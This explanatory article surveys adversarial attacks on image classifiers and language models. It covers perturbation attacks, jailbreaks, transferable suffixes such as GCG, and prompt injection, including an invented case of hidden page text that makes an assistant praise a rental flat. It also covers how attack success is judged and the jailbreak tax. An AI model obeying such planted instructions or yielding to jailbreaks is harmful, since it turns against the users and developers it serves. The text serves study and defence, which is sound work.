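# Adversarial attacks on language models: how models are fooled and what is not yet understood

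## What an adversarial attack on a language model is

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model behave in a way its developers did not intend. A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to hold a conversation. An attack may get such a model to give a wrong answer, comply with a request it normally refuses, or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The attacker changes only the model's input. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing requests are different subjects.

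*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the wider field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. Training adjusts a model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs on a large set of examples are right, so nobody writes down the rules it works by. Good results on those examples guarantee little about an input chosen to make the model fail.

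### The discovery in image classifiers

The research that leads to language models starts with pictures. An image classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers of simple arithmetic units, that takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label:

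$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the picture, written as a list of $m$ pixel intensities between 0 and 1, $r$ is the change, $f$ is the classifier and $l$ is a wrong label the attacker has chosen in advance. The problem is generally too hard to solve exactly when $f$ is a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine that balances keeping the change small against bringing the network's output closer to $l$.

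The search succeeded for every network and every picture they tried. They altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them as ostriches instead. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than one per cent of a pixel's range, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

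Whether a change fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. On pictures of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of average size 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise roughly sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper way to get that direction. Training a network already involves computing a gradient, which gives, for each number, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the network's error. They took the gradient with respect to the pixels and moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

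$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\eta$ is the resulting change. One step was enough. On the classifier GoogLeNet they changed a picture's label with $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image file. With a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%. They put the weakness down to the nearly linear way in which such networks respond to their inputs.

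The problem is still open after more than a decade of work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially the 2013 definition, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even this "toy" version of the problem largely unsolved.

### Why text is different

Most differences between attacks on images and attacks on text arise because a pixel can change slightly and a word cannot. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of early attacks on text, points out that if an attacker slightly changes the numbers a model uses to represent a word, the result usually matches no word. Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change to an image, since a reader or a spelling checker can spot a single altered letter. And a small edit can change what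 a sentence means. If an attacker deletes the "not" from a review, the model should give a different answer, so a different answer doesn't mean the model was fooled.

This leaves the word "small" without an agreed measure. Researchers have tried several, and it is easy to construct cases where each goes wrong:

- Edit distance counts the changed characters. "The bridge is not safe" and "The bridge is now safe" differ by one letter.
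- The Jaccard coefficient compares the sets of words in two texts. It rates "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical.
- Distance between word vectors depends on which words occur in similar contexts, and "hot" and "cold" do.
- Perplexity, a score for how improbable a language model finds a text, picks up clumsy sentences but has nothing to do with whether the meaning survived.

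*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) gives two reasons why the formula for attacks on images breaks down for text. The distance between two sentences has no clear definition, and minimizing that distance requires a gradient, which cannot be computed directly for discrete input.

With chat models, the limit on the size of the change to the input mostly disappears. Rando and colleagues explain that image research needed this limit because the right label depends on the picture, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't show that the model made a mistake. But if a model should never produce certain instructions, producing them is a failure whatever the input was, so any text of any length is a possible attack.

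Rando and colleagues doubt that this makes language models easier to defend, even though "never do this" seems a simpler goal than "give the right label for every picture". They doubt it partly because an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that work on language models may repeat the image field's cycle of flawed defences and corrected evaluations, with a much vaguer target. Two laboratories can compare a result such as "this classifier fails at $\epsilon = 0.007$", but research on jailbreaks has nothing quite like it.

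### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ entries. Software converts the text into a sequence of whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each between 1 and $V$. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ sequences of twenty tokens, too many for an attacker to try them all.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) learned for that token during training. Because embeddings are continuous, an attacker who can see inside the model can compute gradients with respect to them, even though the text he enters must still consist of whole tokens.

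The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the vector at every position. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its activation. Szegedy and colleagues picked random directions in the activation space of their image networks and collected the pictures that lay furthest along each one. These pictures had as much in common as those that most strongly activated any single unit, so meaning seemed to belong to the space as a whole rather than to individual units. This finding has since proved useful, and much of the research on refusal also looks for directions in activation space.

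Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every earlier token and mixes information from those tokens into the current token's vector in proportion to the weights. This is how a pronoun's vector can come to include information about the noun it stands for. In the standard design, nothing in this mechanism depends on who wrote the earlier tokens.

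At the end of the stack comes a probability for every possible next token. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, and the probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens as a product:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each token of the reply becomes part of the input for the next. As a result, a reply that begins with agreement tends to continue that way.

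A chat template gives the model's input the form of a conversation. It is a fixed layout in which the software places the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from that last marker. An ordinary user controls only the text in their own turn. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and when an assistant looks up a web page or opens an email, that text goes into the same sequence.

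Developers first train the model to predict text scraped from the internet, which, as Zou and colleagues note, contains a good deal of objectionable material. Safety training comes afterward, when developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, more selective body of material) so that it refuses harmful requests. Zou and colleagues describe this as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce the harmful content.

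### What the attacker wants

The simplest aim of an attack is to make the model give a wrong answer, as with the pictures. Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customer reviews into praise and complaints. One customer writes that her kettle leaks and she regrets buying it. The kettle's maker swaps one word in her review for a rarer synonym. A human reader would still see a complaint, but the model files the review under praise.

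A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses to answer. He then asks the same question as part of a quiz for librarians, and the chatbot names the murderer. The answer is a failure because it is correct and the chatbot was trained to withhold it.

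In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is usually the user. For example, a traveller might ask her assistant to summarise the reviews of a holiday flat, not knowing that the landlord has added a line to the page, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to call the flat the best in town. The assistant then repeats this claim in its summary. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish prompt injections, which defeat the intentions of the user, from jailbreaks, which defeat those of the model's designer. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while an injected instruction can make an assistant with access to someone's accounts leak private data, delete files or send emails.

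Terms vary between authors. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that produce wrong predictions as "evasion" and attacks by the user as "direct prompting". They call the landlord's trick "indirect prompt injection", while Nasr and colleagues call it "prompt injection". A single attack can also fall into more than one category. For example, if a planted text asks for something the model would refuse, it also has to contain a jailbreak.

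### Access, universal attacks and transfer

What an attacker can do depends on how much of the model he can see. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does, so he can observe every activation and compute gradients. With black-box access, he can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues split the black-box case according to whether the attacker also receives the model's scores for the possible next tokens or only the finished text. If a change of wording raises the chance of compliance from 1% to 3%, an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the change helped, whereas one who sees only text will most likely get a refusal both times.

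Most attacks are made for one request, but a universal attack works on many. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes the image version, a single faint pattern that, when added to almost any natural photograph, is likely to make a classifier mislabel it. Finding the pattern takes work, but after that an attacker only has to add it to each new image.

That pattern also worked on networks other than the one the researchers had computed it for. This is called transfer, when an attack works on a model or a request it was not built for. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer between models in 2013. They built adversarial examples for six small digit classifiers and tested each set on the other five, which got between 2% and 87% of them wrong, depending on the pair. For the two networks with sigmoid hidden layers, the range was 2% to 48%. Random noise larger than most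 of the adversarial distortions caused those two networks no errors.

Transfer matters because it makes black-box models easier to attack. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights secret and can limit or block an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests. An attacker with an open model on his own computer can use its gradients and make unlimited attempts without being monitored. If what he finds also works on the closed model, keeping the weights secret has done little to protect it. Zhang and colleagues report that attackers in image research who had no similar model queried the target, trained a substitute on its answers, and attacked the substitute.

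Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can work for chat models. They used open models, mainly from the Vicuna family, to search for a single string of tokens that would get many refused requests answered, then tried the results on commercial systems. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the gap may exist because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled some of the targets more than others. The results show that an attack can transfer from an open model to a closed one, but all of these systems are now old, so the success rates don't indicate how often an attack would transfer today.

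The invented cases suggest that these attacks do not all exploit the same flaw. A model with no safety training cannot be jailbroken, because it refuses nothing, yet it might still misclassify the kettle review. The assistant that praised the flat may not have misread anything. It followed an instruction, as its developers trained it to do, but the instruction came from the wrong person. A defence that fixes one of these failures could leave the others unchanged, so each kind of attack has to be examined separately to find which property of the trained model it exploits.

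## How researchers decide that an attack has worked

Some attacks are easy to score because a program can check the result, such as whether a classifier labelled the kettle review positive or whether an assistant sent an email its user never asked for. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the output is free text, and someone has to decide whether it complies with the request. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is slightly misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that work, but most papers compute the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets answered. That share depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many answers they sampled for each, what they counted as success, and who or what judged the answers.

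### Which requests

Researchers start from a fixed list of harmful requests, and the early lists were poor. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with their attack, has 520 requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 of these that ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that topic gets credit 24 times. Another list includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which presumably wasn't in the model's training data, so the model couldn't reveal it.

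Souly and colleagues compiled a replacement set of 313 requests in six categories that all the major providers forbid. They checked that current models refused each request and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to identify models that look safe only because they refuse harmless requests too.

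Including requests that aren't really harmful raises the measured success rate of an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests used in a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. With no attack, the open model Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of them and Vicuna 7B answered 52%. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category.

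### Refusal phrases and useful answers

The simplest way to judge a reply is to search it for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and count every reply without one as a success. But a reply can contain no refusal and still be useless. The chatbot that is supposed to keep the ending of the detective novel secret might answer, "What a delicious question! It was the last person you would suspect." A phrase search would count this as a jailbreak, even though it doesn't identify the culprit.

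Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and gave as an example the opening of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and read the full replies, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores how much a reply would help the attacker. A language model reads the original request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

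$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot names the butler (specific: 5, rescaled to 1) but gives muddled reasons (convincing: 3, rescaled to 0.5), the reply scores 0.75.

To test StrongREJECT, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated replies by 0.484 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.012. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated higher tended to be ones people rated lower. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.846.

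The JailbreakBench judge gives a plain yes or no. Chao and colleagues chose it by running six candidates on 300 replies, with the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. Five of them show the range:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as successes | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
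| HarmBench | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They picked Llama-3-70B, an open model, with their own prompt. The experts agreed with one another only about 95% of the time, so there isn't much room to improve on 90.7%. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar gap on 100 other replies, with 62.0% agreement for a keyword judge and 92.0% for GPT-4.

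A judge that does well in its creators' own test may do worse elsewhere. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. On the first set, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best at 92.3%. The JailbreakBench judge was among the weakest. On the second set, which contained no refusals, only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes had been labelled successes by people. Mu replaced the language model behind five of the six judges, so this is a test of their prompts and procedures and doesn't overturn the 90.7%. The first set came from the creators of JADES, but JADES also did best on the second.

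People don't always agree with each other either, especially on finer questions. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.63 on whether it enabled harm and 0.54 on whether it legitimised harm.

### One answer or the best of ten

A chat model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A single sample says little about a prompt that works only some of the time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore sampled ten answers to every prompt, scored each with StrongREJECT, and defined two measures:

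$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer. Suppose a prompt gets nine scores of 0 and one of 0.9. Its strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. Another prompt that scores 0.3 every time has a strength of 0.3 and a success of 0.3. The second prompt is stronger, but an attacker who can try ten times and keep the best answer would prefer the first. Angell and colleagues count a jailbreak as having worked on a target model if its best score reaches 0.5, and they use its strength on one model to predict whether it will work on another.

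Allowing more tries raises the success rate without any improvement in the attack. If a prompt works 5% of the time and the samples are independent, the chance that it works at least once in ten is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Attempts may not be independent in practice, for instance if the provider blocks the account after the third refusal. An average success rate of 5% over many requests may mean that every request has a 5% chance on each try, in which case ten tries raise the rate to about 40%. It may also mean that one request in twenty always works and the others never do, in which case ten tries leave the rate at 5%. How the success rate grows with repeated attempts therefore depends on how the chances vary between requests, and in some experiments the growth follows a power law.

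Chouldechova and colleagues show how much sampling more answers for one attack than another can distort a comparison. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search of Zou and colleagues. But they sampled 392 answers per request for their own attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while they sampled only one for GCG. If each sample had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

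They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, sending it the 160 requests of Chu and colleagues, unaltered, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. At least one of the 50 tries succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. The tame requests on the list probably account for part of the 83%, but a jailbreak scored on the best of 50 tries should at least do better than 50 tries without it.

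### The dispute over the jailbreak tax

An attack may also make the model's answer worse. Souly and colleagues found the first signs of this when they tested 37 jailbreaks on harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and on harmless exam questions to GPT-4o, so that a bad answer couldn't be due to unwillingness. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of these answers most.

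Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, removed the need to judge harmful text altogether. They took questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics, and made models refuse them. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, they did this with a system prompt and, on the two smaller ones, also with fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded school mathematics so that it was about bombs or drug deals, which set off the model's existing safety training, and used the same problems about unicorns as a control. Then they ran eight attacks and measured

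$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

where "before" is the accuracy of the model without the added refusals, and "after" is its accuracy under attack on the questions it didn't refuse.

The tax varied widely between attacks. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to over 99% of the questions, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, and the tax was no smaller for the larger Llama models than for the smaller ones.

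Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic disagree on that last point in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguise the text with a cipher. The test questions were harmless and multiple-choice, mainly in biology. For each combination of jailbreak, model and question set, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

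Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Two thirds of Opus 4.6's loss came from one of the five question sets, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four, it lost about 3 points on average. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box search for text to put in front of a request, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% and got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the filters on the three models that had them.

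In both papers, the size of the tax depends on the attack, and for some attacks it is almost zero. The papers disagree about whether the tax is smaller for more capable models, and the choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. More capable models are better at decoding ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. The largest taxes in the 2025 experiments came from PAIR, which surrounds the question with emotional appeals and fictional scenarios, and it isn't obvious that these would distract a more capable model less. Zhu and colleagues used no attack that needs a second model to write it, so they didn't test PAIR on Opus. Their results come from a single company's models, though their conclusion is unfavorable to that company's safeguards.

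Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training open-ended biology tasks that required many steps and searches. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice questions. The agents often failed to keep using the cipher as instructed, so it's unclear how much performance a more careful attacker would lose.

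### What a weak judge does to a success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. If an attack truly works on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the success rate a researcher should expect to measure is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes.

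Suppose an attack works on 90% of requests to the model it was built for and 5% of requests to another model. With the error rates that Chao and colleagues found for checking for refusal phrases, the measured rates would be 88% and 66%, so the attack would seem to transfer very well. With the error rates of their Llama-3-70B judge, the measured rates would be 86% and 16%. Checking for refusal phrases distorts the second model's rate more because it often counts failed attacks as successes, and more attacks fail on that model.

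A judge's real error rate also depends on the kind of replies it is judging. A phrase search can easily detect refusals in standard phrases, but a model confused by a nonsense suffix may ramble without refusing or helping. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that such suffixes lead judges to report too many successes. Subtracting the success rate without the attack, as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) does in its tests of transfer, corrects for mistakes the judge makes with or without the suffix, but not for those the suffix causes.

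Judges' errors also distort comparisons between models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge more often misses successes on the first model and more often counts failures as successes on the second. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges tested on one model's replies become less accurate on other models' replies, and *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two judges' success rates for the same models differed by about 30%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changing only the style of the replies could increase the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

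Two papers that report success rates of 60% and 80% may therefore differ in their requests, samples and judges as well as in their attacks, and some papers don't say how they computed the rate. For a fair comparison, researchers often have to rerun the older attack in their own set-up, which takes considerable labour and computing, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). Chao and colleagues publish the prompts and replies behind their results, so anyone with a better judge can score them again.

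## Why small changes make models give wrong answers

It is easy to check whether a model has mislabeled a picture, and researchers have studied the causes of this failure for longer than those of any other failure that attacks produce. They have proposed three main explanations, all from work on image classifiers: the nearly linear arithmetic inside networks, faint patterns in the training data, and, most recently, the way networks pack many concepts into few dimensions.

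### Many tiny changes that add up

The linear explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who started with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the attacker's change, the output becomes

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. He changes the output most by raising every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, so that all the terms in $w^\top \eta$ have the same sign. The output then moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ is the number of inputs.

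Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each input changes by 0.01, each input moves the output by 0.0001 on average. A hundred inputs move it by 0.01, and 10,000 move it by 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the same change to each would move the output by about 15.

Random noise doesn't add up this way, because its effects mostly cancel. If all 10,000 weights are 0.01 in size and each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the output typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of the change an attacker can cause. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that a small change in the right direction does more harm than much larger noise.

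Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are easy to attack because their components behave almost linearly, whereas the usual suspicion in 2014 was that the networks were too nonlinear. Designers prefer such components because they are easier to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a purely linear classifier has the same weakness. Their classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% under attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

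They also moved a picture step by step along the attack direction and recorded a deep network's scores for the ten digits. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of $\epsilon$. If the failures sat in small pockets of a highly curved function, the wrong label should have appeared and disappeared as $\epsilon$ varied.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity more strictly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found them in different regions, and the attack direction crossed more region boundaries than random directions did.

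The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion is probably too strong. A path can cross many boundaries while the slope hardly changes at any of them, and the sum $\epsilon m n$ only requires the slope to stay roughly constant over the whole path. The result does rule out exact linearity around each picture.

A bigger gap is that the linear explanation doesn't explain why a trained network relies on signals so faint that a tiny change can overturn them. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves showed that a network doesn't have to rely on such signals. They tried adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. This reduced a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's components were still nearly linear, so vulnerability depends on what a network has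 learned as well as on its components.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on faint signals because those signals do predict the label. Suppose some fine grain in a collection of photographs makes thousands of pixels 0.002 brighter on average in pictures of dogs and 0.002 darker in pictures of cats. Nobody would see it, but a network that adds it up over all those pixels can tell dogs from cats. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.007 can turn the dog grain into the cat grain. The shape of the ears also separates dogs from cats, but the attacker can't alter it without people noticing.

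Their definitions make this precise for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

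A non-robust feature, like the grain, helps a network predict the right answer, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns such features along with the robust ones.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label. For each picture in a training set, they chose a different class, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary classifier assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog, but it was now labelled "cat", and only the adversarial change suggested a cat. They trained the new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

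They chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule such as "every dog becomes a cat". The two image collections were CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
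| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is the most informative figure, even though it is the lowest. Under the fixed rule, every visible sign of a dog goes with the label "cat" during training. A network that learned only from what people can see would label clean photographs of dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. Guessing would get 10% right. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the adversarial changes and found the same patterns in clean photographs.

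In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. They started from randomly chosen pictures and altered each until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as a given training picture. The altered pictures contained mainly the features that this robust network used. A new network trained on them without adversarial examples was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

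The training method was the same in both cases and only the pictures differed, so the result counts against any explanation based only on the arithmetic of networks. It is consistent with the sum $\epsilon m n$, since a network can still add up tiny changes, but it suggests that the data determine which ones matter.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Other researchers soon published replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) collected in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. One objection was that the adversarial changes might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features, from which the new network learned a little about real cats. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88% on the randomly relabelled pictures, a substantial share that still leaves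 most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection is also weaker for the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, because the robust features of each picture point to the wrong answer.

Preetum Nakkiran made a different objection. He built adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say they showed that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, without ruling out others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the other kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots that come from one network's weights and don't correspond to any pattern in the data. Only some adversarial examples are features, so the title of the 2019 paper is stronger than its experiments can support.

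Researchers also disagree about how strange the non-robust features are. Goh replied that the formal definition of a non-robust feature also covers a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network trained on such mixtures wouldn't have done well on clean pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with meaningful ones. A few pixels of fur texture, for example, might look like noise when cut out of the picture. The paper used this connection to build attacks that transferred well to other networks.

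### Why attacks on one classifier work on another

A good explanation should also account for transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one network also causes errors in others. Different networks often give the example the same wrong label, which would be unlikely if each network had its own random flaws.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all such networks resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. To test this, they built adversarial examples for a deep network and showed them to two simpler classifiers, one linear and one made of units that respond only near a particular point. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the other classifier were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time. The classifiers were choosing among ten digits, so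 even the lower figure is well above chance, and linear behaviour seems to explain only part of the agreement.

If networks share non-robust features, attacks should transfer between them. Two networks that both use the grain in the dog photographs will both fail when an attacker reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered by attacks on a network called ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. Attacks built for ResNet-50 worked most often on the designs that learned most from these pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's result also supports this explanation. He built his adversarial examples so that they would not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

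In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for a geometric explanation of why attacks transfer between models. They found that the adversarial directions around a picture of a digit span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that the spaces for two networks overlap considerably. The boundaries where the two networks switch from one label to another also lay close together, in harmless directions as well as adversarial ones. But they also constructed cases where attacks failed to transfer, so attacks don't always transfer between models that learn the same task.

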